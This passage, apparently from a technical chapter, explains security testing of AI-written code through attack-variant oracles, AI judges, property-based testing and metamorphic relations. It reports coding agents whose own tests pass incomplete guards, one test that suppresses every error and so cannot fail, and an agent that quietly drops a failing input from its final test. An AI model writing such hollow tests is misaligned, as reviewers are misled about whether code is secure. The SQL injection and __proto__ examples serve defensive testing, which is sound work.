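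Two AI agents divide the work. The first reads only the public record of the vulnerability, such as the CVE entry, and has no access to the project's code. It writes a security invariant, meaning an effect that must always hold, and a set of attack variants. Each variant describes a different way to cause the harm through something the attacker controls, and what an observer would see if the attack worked. The agent also lists details, such as output formatting, that tests must ignore because correct programs may differ on them. It lists no defences, because naming one would steer the tests towards it.

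The second agent works inside the project and turns every variant into tests. It can apply the historical fix to check whether its tests pass, but it is not supposed to derive expected results from the fix. If a vulnerability can make the program hang, the test needs a time limit so that a hang counts as a failure. A missing library or failed connection never counts as evidence about security. If the agent cannot meet these rules, it submits nothing.

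A tester can follow the same procedure by hand:

1. State the harmful effect.
2. List the ways an attacker could cause it.
3. Observe whether the effect occurs, and ignore which defence prevented it.

Markdownify, a Python library that converts web pages to Markdown, shows why tests should check for the harmful effect rather than a particular fix. It wrote one "#" for each heading level and read the level from the tag's name, so a tag named "h2000000000" made the library try to write two billion characters. The official fix treats every level above six as six, and the maintainers' test requires that behaviour. Four solutions by coding agents failed this test because they treated such tags as ordinary text, which is just as safe. All four passed the AuraForge tests, which checked that a huge heading number still produces a short output.

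The list of ways an attacker might get in matters just as much. When someone logged in to the error-monitoring service Sentry through a company's identity system, using an email address that already had a Sentry account, Sentry offered to link that identity to the account. Only the account's owner should be able to confirm the link. The maintainers' test covered an attempt to confirm it while logged out. Four agent solutions checked only that somebody was logged in, so they passed, although any logged-in attacker could take over the account. The AuraForge tests also covered an attempt by a different logged-in user and caught all four. Version B's sharing check has much the same flaw.

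For the file service, the harmful effect is that someone receives text from a file that they neither own nor have a share of. The ways in include the file name, the owner's name and every feature that returns file contents, such as previews. The attackers should include strangers, people with a share of some other file, and owners of accounts with similar names. A check for the effect can be short:

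```
before the test:
    write a different random marker into every file

after each request:
    for each file whose marker appears in the reply:
        if requester != owner_of(file) and
           not share_exists(file = file, reader = requester):
            fail
```

The check must use the test's own records of who owns each file and who it is shared with. If it called the program's permission code instead, it would repeat that code's mistakes. It accepts a refusal, an empty reply or an error page, and it catches both faults in version B on any request that triggers them. It would miss a reply that contains only part of a file or encodes the marker, and it doesn't detect whether a file exists. Like any security test, it also needs functional tests alongside it.

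### How much secure code the tests wrongly reject

Wang and colleagues report that their tests cut the false-rejection rate by 83.23% compared with tests written by the projects' maintainers. They ran both test suites on two coding agents' solutions to tasks that had both, and kept 2,450 solutions that passed the functional tests.

The two suites agreed on 2,271 of these, and Wang and colleagues took the shared verdict as correct. For the other 179, an AI judge attacked each solution and decided which suite was right. This process labelled 635 solutions secure. The maintainers' suites wrongly rejected 106 of them (16.7%) and the AuraForge suites 18 (2.8%), a fall of 83.0% based on the counts, or 83.23% if calculated from the rounded percentages. The detection rates were almost the same, at 98.3% for the maintainers' suites and 98.6% for AuraForge.

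The improvement is real, but its measured size depends on assuming that the two suites are right whenever they agree. The 1,760 solutions that both suites rejected all count as vulnerable, even if some are secure. If 50 of them were secure, the wrong rejections would rise to 156 and 68, and the cut would shrink to 56%. Similarly, any vulnerable solutions that both suites accepted count as secure, so both detection rates are probably somewhat too high.

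The causes of the wrong rejections support the advice to observe the effect. In 68 of the maintainers' 106 cases, the test required some detail of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message. Only 4 of the AuraForge suites' 18 cases had this cause. Observing the effect explains only part of the difference, because on tasks where both suites mostly checked for the attack's effect, the maintainers' suites still rejected 12.7% of secure solutions and AuraForge's rejected 3.1%. An otherwise sensible test can reject a secure solution because of a single overly specific check.

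Half of AuraForge's wrong rejections came from time or memory limits that even the official fix exceeded on some runs. Wang and colleagues suggest checking instead for a refusal or a bound on the amount of work.

The AuraForge suites also accepted 25 vulnerable solutions. In 11 cases, the tests tried one attack input, but a similar one still worked. In the other 14, the tests could not have detected the vulnerable behaviour, often because they replaced part of the program with a stand-in that did not perform the dangerous step. In one of these 14 cases, a faulty check counted any error as a blocked attack, but the program let the path traversal through and then failed for an unrelated reason. The same mistake is possible in the example from Patir and colleagues, where the program also fails after the breach.

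### Static analysers as oracles

A static analyser is a tempting substitute because it needs no inputs and no running program. In the main experiments of *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted generated code as secure when the static analyser CodeQL found no vulnerability in it.

In the file service, a rule that flags every folder check without a final slash can both raise false alarms and miss real faults. Its alarm is correct for version B. But suppose the service names folders by six-digit account numbers and keeps nothing else in /data. No six-digit number is the beginning of another, so "/data/000417" can match only one folder. The missing slash is then harmless, and the alarm is false. The rule also misses the sharing fault, which has no telltale pattern.

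The manual check by Chen and colleagues showed that false alarms are common in practice. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, warns that sorting through an analyser's alarms can take more developer time than the defects are worth. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 analysers from the research literature. Together the analysers can detect 161 kinds of weakness, but most focus on a few well-known ones, such as injection and memory errors, and the vulnerabilities they find are rarely exploitable.

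Combining analysers lets a tester choose whether to reduce misses or false alarms, but it doesn't eliminate either. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues counted code as vulnerable if either CodeQL or a second analyser, SonarQube, raised an alarm. That rule reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Sajadi and colleagues made the opposite choice by requiring two analysers to flag the same file. Neither rule detects a fault that both analysers miss.

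Analysers are useful for flagging suspicious code and catching well-known insecure patterns before anyone runs the program. They shouldn't be relied on for the final decision about whether AI-written code is secure, because such code often contains a defence that looks right. In the failures that Patir and colleagues audited, nine of ten programs that mishandled outside input included a guard that didn't cover the actual attack.

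### AI models as judges

Patir and colleagues use an AI model, GPT-5 nano, to judge whether a program withstood an attack. The model receives the code, the attack, the execution trace and a description of the required outcome, so it can recognise a breach that isn't visible in the output.

The judge was compared with human verdicts on 307 cases, 153 of them about security. On the security cases, about 11% of those it accepted were insecure, and it wrongly rejected about 14% of the secure ones. Two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did about as well on the full set, so a better model may not help much when the evidence stays the same. Accuracy also varied by type of weakness. Half of the code injection cases the judge accepted were insecure, but there were only six code injection cases in total, far too few to estimate a rate.

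This is good enough to compare models across thousands of tests. When Patir and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors on their ranking, the top model almost never changed. But this isn't good enough to approve a particular change to a permission check, where one wrong acceptance lets the vulnerability through.

The judge in the AuraForge study, a Claude Opus model, had the harder task of writing its own attack, showing that the attack worked on the old vulnerable code and failed on the official fix, and then running it against the new solution. Wang and colleagues checked 33 of its rulings by hand and overturned two. In one, involving the email library nodemailer, the judge had called a solution secure after the judge's attacks failed, but a slightly different address, with a space after a closing quotation mark, still got through. The 33 included every ruling in which the judge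 had only medium confidence, so its overall accuracy may be higher than this sample suggests.

Running an attack also produces evidence that people can check. If an AI judge produces a request that returns alice's private file to bob, a person can repeat it, and a tester can add it to the permanent suite. An opinion about a trace is much harder to check or reuse. When the judge finds no attack, though, the reliability of its verdict depends on which attacks it tried.

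### When one model writes both the code and the oracle

A coding agent can write a feature and its security tests in one session, but if it overlooks an attack while writing the code, it will probably overlook it again while writing the tests. None of Kimi-K3's 33 checks used a malicious file, which fits this pattern. Patir and colleagues found the same thing when they audited failures by coding agents. An incomplete guard passed the agent's own tests, so the agent did not revise it.

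Separating testing from coding removes one cause of the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the overly specific tests, single-input tests and misleading stand-ins to writing tests with one implementation in mind. A tester, human or AI, who writes down the harmful effect before seeing the code cannot copy the code's assumptions. A separate tester can also be given information the coder didn't have, such as the public record of earlier vulnerabilities.

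A second copy of the same model has had the same training, so an attack unfamiliar to one copy is unfamiliar to the other. A model from another company probably helps somewhat, but the companies train their models on much of the same public text. Patir and colleagues checked whether their judge favoured code from its own model family, GPT, and found no sign of it. The judge wrongly accepted roughly 10% of the faulty GPT-written cases and 20% of those from other families. But it was told which attack to consider, so the result is weak evidence of which attacks a model would think of by itself.

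Using separate models to write the code and the tests also can't make up for a policy that nobody has written down. If both models assume that sharing a file means sharing its folder, the tests will accept the wrong behaviour. A person has to decide what sharing a file allows. This can be quick, because a rule such as "bob may read only the files shared with him" is a single sentence, and someone who would never read 2,500 lines of generated code can still approve it.

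AuraForge's results probably overstate how well the method would work on new code, because its first agent starts from a description of a known vulnerability, and no such description exists for a newly written feature. When the code is a change to an existing program, the tester has more information, because the requests the old version refused and the record of past repairs both exist before the coding agent starts work. They remain independent of that agent as long as it cannot rewrite the old expected results along with the code.

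## Property-based testing

The marker check for the file service works on any request, but the tester still needs a source of requests. In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, which is a statement that must hold for every valid input, and a generator that produces the inputs. A testing tool then runs the program on generated inputs and looks for a counterexample, an input for which the property is false.

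Naziri and colleagues write the statement under test as

for every *x* in *X*, if *pre*(*x*) then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the program, *X* is the set of all inputs and *P* is the property. The precondition *pre* picks out the valid inputs. In tests of ordinary behaviour, these are the inputs the program promises to handle. A sorting function can demand a list, and it isn't a bug if the function fails on something else. A security test needs a wider precondition, because attackers don't keep to what the documentation asks for. For the file service, any string that fits in a request counts as a valid input, even if the right response is to refuse it.

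Property-based testing overlaps with fuzzing. The documentation for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, treats the two terms as largely interchangeable, but says fuzzing grew out of security and crash-finding, while property-based testing emphasises detailed rules about correct behaviour.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a small tool of the same name for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes each property as a function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck calls it on 100 random inputs. One example property is that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer gets the order wrong, QuickCheck can refute the property on the first try, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

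QuickCheck enforces a precondition by discarding inputs that don't meet it, which can skew the inputs that remain. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Lists with zero or one element are always sorted, but only about half of two-element lists are, and longer lists are even less likely to be. In one run of 100 tests, only 19 used a list with more than one element. An insertion function that fails only on longer lists could easily pass such a run. Claessen and Hughes recommend writing a generator that produces sorted lists directly.

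The Python library Hypothesis (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019) works in much the same way and also tries 100 inputs by default. The number of runs can differ, according to its documentation. A test over the whole numbers from 0 to 19 stops after 20 runs because nothing is left to try. Discarded inputs don't count towards the 100, so a test that keeps only even numbers makes about 200 attempts.

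When a test fails, the input is often long and cluttered. Shrinking is the search for a smaller input that still makes the test fail. Suppose a generator finds the prefix fault in version B with this file name:

```
drafts/./../../alice2/./notes.txt
```

A single dot means "this folder". Deleting the first three segments leaves "../alice2/./notes.txt", which still returns the other user's notes. Deleting the remaining single dot leaves "../alice2/notes.txt", which does too. Deleting any other segment makes the failure disappear, so the developer sees only the parts of the request needed to reach the file in the neighbouring folder.

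*Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains how Hypothesis shrinks inputs. Hypothesis records the random choices a generator makes. To shrink a failing input, it shortens or simplifies that record and runs the generator again on the result. In one of the paper's examples, the record for a lopsided tree falls from 25 bits to 7. The final input isn't always the smallest possible, because Hypothesis tries only certain kinds of simplification.

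The generator builds every shrunk input, so each one is something it could have produced without shrinking. If the generator makes only requests that an attacker could send, the shrunk request is also a possible attack, and a developer can replay it.

### Properties that express security rules

Five forms of property cover many security requirements.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Containment | No reply contains text from a file that the requester neither owns nor has a share of |
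| Round trip | A file that alice saves comes back unchanged when she asks for it |
| Refusal outside a grammar | The service refuses every new user name that isn't 3 to 20 lower-case letters and digits |
| No effect without permission | A request from someone who may only read leaves every stored file and share unchanged |
| Bound on time or memory | A search of a 10,000-character text finishes within two seconds |

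Containment applies to commands as well as files. Wienczkowski's example is a rule that no database command built from user input contains unescaped special characters. Escaping marks a character, such as a quotation mark, as plain text so that the database doesn't treat it as part of the command. The rule is easy to check, but it describes one defence rather than the harm of a user's text acting as an instruction.

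A security test suite needs at least one round-trip property, even though such a property looks purely functional. Without one, a service that refuses every request would pass.

A grammar is a set of exact rules for which strings are well formed. To test that a program rejects all other strings, it is usually better to make one change to a well-formed string, such as adding a slash at the end, than to generate random strings. Most random strings break the rules so badly that even a weak check rejects them. The test also needs its own copy of the grammar, because otherwise it would accept whatever the program accepts.

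To check that a request made without permission has no effect, the tester compares the relevant state before and after the request. This state can include more than stored files. In JavaScript, for example, objects inherit from a shared parent object, which a program can reach through a field called `__proto__`. If a function merges two objects carelessly, an attacker can supply an object with a field of that name and change the shared parent. Every other object in the program may then appear to have a field such as "isAdmin" set to true. This flaw is called prototype pollution.

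*Detect prototype pollution automatically* (Dubien, 2023) describes how the maintainers of fast-check, a property-based testing library for JavaScript, added this ability. They first made the generators produce dangerous field names more often. Tests could then trigger the flaw but not detect it, because the merge raised no error. The maintainers then released an add-on that checks whether the shared objects have changed. Using both, Dubien tested a version of the popular library lodash that had a known prototype pollution flaw, and the test failed after nine inputs.

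Bounds catch attacks that tie up a machine, such as search patterns that take an enormous time to match. Ordinary random inputs rarely come near the worst case, but Schemathesis, a tool that uses Hypothesis to test web services, has an option to steer generation towards inputs that slow the service down. The bound needs some slack to avoid wrong rejections like AuraForge's.

A property is useful only if a test can check whether it holds. Naziri and colleagues describe this problem in cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it classified a line. An AI-written test checked this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so an error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting.

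### Reaching the prefix fault

Suppose a test always sends requests as alice for files in her own folder, so only the file name varies. Suppose also that alice2 has only one file, notes.txt, and that no other user name begins with "alice". To find the prefix fault in version B, the test must then request "../alice2/notes.txt".

The simplest generator draws random characters. The failing name has 19 characters, so even a generator that always draws exactly 19 characters from an alphabet of 40 chooses among about 3 × 10³⁰ equally likely names. At a million requests a second, it would take around 10¹⁷ years on average to find the failing one.

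A better generator puts together pieces that mean something in a file path. This one draws three segments from a list of ten tokens and joins them with slashes:

```
TOKENS = "..", ".", "alice", "alice2", "bob",
         "notes.txt", "report.txt", "drafts", "etc", "passwd"

repeat n times:
    name  = three random tokens joined by "/"
    reply = read_B("alice", "alice", name)
    apply the marker check to reply
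```

There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible names, and exactly one of them triggers the fault. If *p* is the chance that one input triggers it, the chance that *n* independent inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test therefore finds the fault with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, this is about 10% at Hypothesis's default of 100 inputs, 63% at 1,000 and 95% at 3,000. One passing run at the default setting is therefore very weak evidence that the code is free of this fault.

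The generator can be improved further by having it pick a file at random from those already listed in the test set-up and write the path to it from alice's folder. If there are ten files, one input in ten triggers the fault.

| Generator | Chance per input | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 3,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 random characters | about 4 × 10⁻³¹ | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
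| Three of ten tokens | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| Path to one of ten existing files | 1 in 10 | 99.997% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The choice of generator therefore matters much more than the number of runs. The token generator would need about 10,500 inputs to match 100 from the last generator, and no realistic number of runs would be enough for random characters.

The generator of existing files writes only tidy paths, so it would miss a fault that depends on a doubled slash or a stray dot. Testers can avoid this by mixing generators. If half the inputs come from the tokens and half from the existing files, 100 inputs still find the prefix fault more than 99% of the time.

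The formula assumes independent draws, but Hypothesis's draws aren't quite independent because it keeps track of what it has tried. If it never repeated a name, it would be certain to find the fault within 1,000 inputs. The formula gives a 63% chance of finding the fault with either two runs of 500 inputs or ten runs of 100, but the Schemathesis documentation recommends the two longer runs because Hypothesis explores better in them.

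Somebody had to put "alice2" on the token list, and anyone who thought of that name could have written the missing test by hand. But a tester can also build in a suspicion much more general than one request. For example, the test can create its own user accounts and make some of the names by adding a character to an existing name. The tester then has to suspect only that similar names might cause trouble, without knowing which check they would get past. The same generator also tests previews, downloads and any feature that somebody adds later.

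Library authors can supply such suspicions too, as fast-check's maintainers did with dangerous field names. For security assessments, Schemathesis recommends adding a curated wordlist.

Research on systems that track secret data also provides evidence that generators matter. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2014) used QuickCheck to test simplified computers that label each number as secret or public. The property was noninterference, which requires two runs that differ only in secret data to produce the same public results. In an early counterexample, two programs differed only in a secret number. Each program used its secret number as a memory address and stored a public value there, so anyone who read the public memory could work out the secret.

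They tried the obvious repair of labeling the stored value as secret, but QuickCheck found that the label revealed the address because it appeared in a different place in each run. Across all their experiments, their best methods quickly found simple counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. How they generated programs and exactly how they worded the property both greatly affected how long this took. One generator produced usable memory addresses more often than chance, much as the file generator above uses existing files.

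The wording mattered because some faults show up sooner in the middle of a run than at its end, so checking conditions on individual steps could work much better than comparing only the final results. In the file service, a test can check these steps by recording which files the program opens.

### Property tests written by AI models

Property-based testing is less common than testing with fixed examples, largely because good properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to come up with them. The agent reads a piece of Python code and its documentation, proposes properties the code should satisfy based on both, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the cause is a bug in the code or a mistake in the test.

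The agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages for about $5,500. Maaz and colleagues had the model score the reports, drew 50 at random from the top 80% and reviewed them by hand. They judged 28 to be real bugs, and 16 of those worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With a sample of this size, the true share of real bugs in the top 80% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, and the share in the lowest-scoring fifth is probably lower. A stricter ranking did much better, with real bugs in 18 of its 21 top-scoring reports.

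In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues say they looked for bugs in general, not just security vulnerabilities. The bugs they highlight are ordinary. A function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones. Another function was supposed to split a collection into pieces but returned the first piece over and over.

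Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including OpenSSH, the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. In October 2026 they reported that they had filed 180 bugs with the programs' developers, who had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered the other 68. Other people had also reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones.

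Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a tool that detects only crashes would have missed. In one case, the database ArangoDB replaced text correctly unless the original text was empty, in which case it returned "null" and a warning. This is encouraging for security testing, because a faulty permission check also gives a wrong result without crashing.

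The high confirmation rate depends on careful sorting. An AI agent discarded apparent false alarms, and a person reproduced every remaining bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unsorted failures, only nine were real bugs. The generators could also be improved. On the two compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests covered 73% to 85% as much code as the best specialised fuzzer, although the fuzzers could exercise the whole program while the agent's tests targeted 30 features in each. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the fuzzers' inputs with properties that a model takes from the documentation.

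Both studies count bugs of all kinds, so they don't show how often AI-written property tests would catch a security regression such as a weakened permission check. Naziri and colleagues classified a sample of 500 tests and estimate that only about 6% of all the tests mainly checked that the program rejects invalid input. This suggests that the agent would need specific instructions to look for a weakened permission check.

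*Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, by Dakwala, an engineer on Amazon's Kiro, describes a case closer to security. Kiro was building a chat application that had to store users' secret keys for various AI services, each under the name of the service. Kiro wrote the code and a round-trip property: whatever key you save under a name, you get the same key back when you look up that name.

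The test failed on the 75th of its 100 inputs. Shrinking reduced the failing input to a service named `__proto__` with a single space as its key. JavaScript had ignored the attempt to replace the object's parent with a string, so the lookup returned the parent object instead of the key. Kiro fixed the code by storing the keys in an object with no parent and making the lookup safer.

Despite the title, Dakwala says an attacker could not have exploited the fault, because the program discarded the affected object almost immediately and the shared parent never changed. The worry was that a later edit might make the fault dangerous. This is a single case that a vendor chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

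This example shows why the generator matters. Fast-check's developers had included `__proto__` in a built-in list of troublesome strings, so Kiro didn't have to come up with this attack. Nine characters drawn at random from the 95 printable ASCII characters would spell it about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

### How property tests miss vulnerabilities

Some properties are so weak that they pass even when the code is wrong. Wienczkowski's survey describes earlier research in which language models often wrote properties that were wrong or trivial, such as a check that a function returns the right type of value. For the file service, the equivalent would be "every reply is either text or a refusal", which version B satisfies on every request. Weak properties can also seem reasonable. Naziri and colleagues point out that a sorting function can lose half its numbers and still satisfy the property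 "the output is in order".

A mistake in the test code can make even a strong property useless. In one run, the agent that Maaz and colleagues built wrote a test that passed, then noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppresses errors. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug. The agent didn't always notice such mistakes. In their paper, a test for a function that calculates the date of Easter ignores every exception, including the one Python raises when a check fails, so the test as printed can't fail on any date. A quick way to catch such mistakes is to run the test on a program with a known fault, such as version B, and confirm that it fails.

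Other tests check a good property but generate only ordinary inputs. The ArangoDB test described above drew its text from lower-case letters only. That was enough to find the bug with empty text, but the test could never produce a quotation mark, which many injection attacks need. The agent's instructions encourage this. The agent is supposed to generate only inputs that the code expects, and to miss some of those rather than include any unexpected ones. This makes sense for someone who wants bug reports that maintainers will accept, but unexpected inputs matter most in a security test.

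Filters can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose a tester, tired of failures involving strange paths, discards every file name that contains "..". With the token generator, this removes only 27% of the names, but they include the one that triggers the prefix fault. The tool replaces the discarded names and still reports 100 successful inputs. Hypothesis warns about excessive filtering, but a filter this mild is unlikely to trigger the warning, since the library's documentation uses one that discards half of all inputs as a normal example.

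The agent's rules for sorting failures can lead it to add such filters. Under these rules, extreme edge cases that break unstated assumptions are false alarms, and so is a failure on unvalidated input if every caller of the function validates its input first. The second kind may well be a false alarm when the agent writes the test, but if a later edit removes the validation from one of the callers, the input becomes dangerous and the narrowed test no longer produces it.

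Naziri and colleagues saw an agent drop a failing input from a test in this way. While testing a function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent found and reported a failure for calls that gave the function nothing to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who kept only the test would have missed the bug. Naziri and colleagues recommend that tools which write property tests record the inputs they exclude. For security tests, a person should also check whether an attacker could send any of those inputs.

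Finally, a property copied from faulty code will not detect the fault. If an agent reads version B to find out what the service should do, it may conclude that every path the service opens must begin with "/data/alice". Version B satisfies that property on every input, including the attack. Source code was the main basis for about 14% of the properties in the sample that Naziri and colleagues classified, and for 38% of those in software that serves language models.

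Properties taken from code are more useful when they come from the version before the edit. *Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and Pinzger, 2025) describes a tool that turns existing Java tests into property-based ones by analysing the program's code. Its example is a function that removes the minus sign from a number. A test that tries only 0 still passes if somebody breaks the function for all positive numbers. The tool works out from the original code that the function should return every number from zero upwards unchanged, and a test of that property fails on the broken version.

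The same approach would catch the prefix fault. Version A serves only paths that begin with "/data/alice/", including the final slash, and version B breaks that rule. But the tool is far from ready for this. Glock and colleagues tried it on 632 real projects, and only 1.7% made it through the whole process, mainly because the analysis couldn't handle many types of data. Text, including file names, is among the hardest types for it, so for now a person or an AI model has to write this property. Whoever writes it should also check version A against the policy, because the old code may contain mistakes too.

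## Metamorphic testing

The marker check depends on a complete record of who owns each file and who may read it. A tester can keep such a record for a small file service, but large web systems have thousands of pages and many kinds of user, and often nobody has written down who may see what. Metamorphic testing needs less information. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks how the results compare, without knowing the correct result for either one.

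Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two places on a map of two-way roads. On a large map, it is hard to check that a 34-kilometre route is the shortest. But the shortest route from *a* to *b* must be as long as the shortest route from *b* to *a*. If the program gives 34 kilometres one way and 31 the other, at least one answer is wrong.

The request for a route from *a* to *b* is the source input. Swapping the two places is the transformation, the swapped request is the follow-up input, and the rule that the lengths must match is the metamorphic relation. Mai, Pastore and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems*, define a relation as a condition on two or more inputs and their outputs. With one source input *x* and a transformation *θ*, it has the form

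for every *x* in *X*, if *pre*(*x*) then *R*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*θ*(*x*))),

where *f* is the program, *pre* picks out the inputs that the relation covers, and *R* is the required comparison between the two results. In the route example, *pre* demands two-way roads and *R* demands equal lengths.

The route example comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the report that introduced the method. When a test passes, testers usually don't investigate further. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed assuming that the program still has a fault and using the passing result to build new tests that might expose it.

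One of their examples is a search through the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The program repeatedly halves the list, but a bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place. It should then find the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, in fifth and seventh place, but it finds neither.

Two wrong answers can also satisfy a relation, so a relation that holds is fairly weak evidence that the program is correct. For example, a route program that always returns 0 reports the same length in both directions on every map.

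### Overlap with property-based testing

A metamorphic relation is a property that refers to more than one run. QuickCheck's rule about joining and reversing lists is an example, since checking it takes three runs of the reversing function and doesn't require a correctly reversed list for comparison. A tool such as Hypothesis can generate the source inputs, apply the transformation and shrink any input that breaks the relation. Noninterference is also a property that refers to more than one run, so tests of it are both property-based and metamorphic.

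Metamorphic testing reaches a verdict by comparing the replies to related requests. The containment property for the file service applies to each reply separately, so checking it requires knowing whether that requester may read that file. For a metamorphic relation, the tester only needs to know which changes to a request should affect the reply. Any request can therefore serve as a source input, including one from an existing test or a recording of real use.

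The advice about generators still applies. If the source inputs never reach the faulty code, or the transformation changes something the fault doesn't depend on, the relation will hold on every run despite the fault.

### The sharing fault

Under the file service's policy, a share covers one file, so having a share of one file must not change the reply to a request for another. If bob, who may read alice's report.txt, asks for her notes.txt, he must get the same reply as mallory, who has no shares.

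The source input is mallory's request for notes.txt, and the transformation replaces mallory with bob. The precondition is that neither user owns the file or has a share of it. Version A refuses both requests. Version B refuses mallory but sends bob the contents, because it only checks whether alice has shared anything with him. Version B's replies differ, so it breaks the relation.

The generator can easily pick a file that exposes the fault, since any of alice's existing files except report.txt will do. However, no request can trigger the fault if the tester sets up the accounts so that every test user has access to either all of alice's files or none of them.

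A real service might include the requester's name in its replies, and then bob's refusal would differ from mallory's for a harmless reason. The tester can avoid this by using one person before and after a share:

```
repeat n times:
    name   = path to a random file of alice's, except report.txt
    before = read("mallory", "alice", name)
    share alice's report.txt with mallory
    after  = read("mallory", "alice", name)
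    withdraw the share
    if after != before:
        fail
```

The exception for report.txt has to cover every path to the file. The path "drafts/../report.txt" also leads to it, so version A correctly starts returning the file for that path once alice has shared it. A test that excluded only the exact name "report.txt" would report this change as a failure.

This test still passes if a coding agent deletes the permission check altogether, because mallory then receives notes.txt both before and after the share, and the replies are equal. The fixed suite already catches this with a test that checks that mallory is refused notes.txt. Both checks are needed, because that test covers only one reply, and the relation extends it to people who have other shares.

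Detecting the prefix fault requires another relation. Renaming a neighbouring user shouldn't affect what alice can read, so the test renames alice2 to carol and changes the request from "../alice2/notes.txt" to "../carol/notes.txt". Version A refuses both requests, but Version B returns the file for the first and refuses the second.

All of these relations depend on the policy. The sharing relation, for example, would raise false alarms in a service where a share covers the whole folder. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), the lasting weakness of metamorphic testing is that people guess relations or extract them from examples, so the relations may be wrong. Mathematical optimisation is a rare exception because its theory supplies provably valid relations. Security policies offer nothing similar, so someone who knows the policy should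 approve each relation.

### Adding a condition that is always true

Injection attacks suggest a relation that depends less on the policy. Suppose a program looks up notes by author, and builds its database command by pasting in the user's text:

```
SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = '<text>'
```

If the text is "alice", the database returns the titles of alice's notes. An attacker can type `alice' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the author's name early, and the command becomes

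```
SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = 'alice' OR '1'='1'
```

Because 1 always equals 1, every row in the table satisfies the condition, and the attacker gets every author's titles. A secure program treats the whole text as a name, finds no such author and returns nothing.

The relation is that adding an always-true condition to the input must not return more rows. Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, write it as

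|*f*(*x*′)| ≤ |*f*(*x*)|,

where *x* is the source input, *x*′ is the follow-up input and the bars count the rows returned. The table shows what happens when a tester applies it to the vulnerable program above.

| Notes in the test database | Source input | Rows for source input | Rows for follow-up input | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by alice | alice | 3 | 3 | holds |
| 3 by alice, 2 by bob | alice | 3 | 5 | **violated** |
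| 3 by alice, 2 by bob | nobody | 0 | 5 | **violated** |

The program is equally vulnerable in all three rows. In the first, alice wrote every note in the database, so the source query already returns everything and no attack can return more. This could easily happen, since a single-user test database is the quickest to set up. The tester should add a precondition that the source query leaves out at least one row. A source input that matches nothing is best, because then even one row returned by the attack breaks the relation.

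Counting rows also fails if the program never returns more than one row, as a login check might. The source input "bob" returns bob's record, the follow-up input returns the first record in the table, which may be the administrator's, and 1 ≤ 1 holds. A safer relation requires every row returned for the follow-up input to appear in the source result too. This catches the login flaw, but it still holds in the first row of the table.

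### Relations for whole web systems

Mai and colleagues tested whether relations like these work on complete web systems. They started from the 90 testing activities in the testing guide of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. By their analysis, 19 of these need no oracle and existing methods automate another 30. Metamorphic relations could automate 16 (39%) of the remaining 41, and the other 25 need a person to judge the result. They wrote 22 relations to cover those 16 activities.

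Their relation for permission checks uses the site's own menus and links in place of the missing policy. A crawler, a program that clicks through a website automatically, logs in as each user and records every address the site offers that user. The source input is one user's request for a page. The follow-up input is a direct request for the same address by another user, to whom the site never offered it. The two replies must differ, since the second user should get something like an error page. To limit false alarms, the relation skips source requests that ended in an error and second users who supervise the first.

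This relation would catch the sharing fault if the crawler logged in as bob while he had a share of report.txt. The site's menus would list only that file for him, but version B would send notes.txt to him as well as to alice. However, if the coding agent had also made the menus list all of alice's files for bob, the relation would miss the fault, because it would treat notes.txt as a page he is allowed to see.

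Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, later extended the catalogue to 76 relations. These examples show the variety:

| Source input | Transformation | Required comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A user logs in over an encrypted connection | Use an unencrypted connection | The reply differs, because the login must fail |
| Someone signs up, confirms an email address and logs in | Leave out the confirmation | The login fails |
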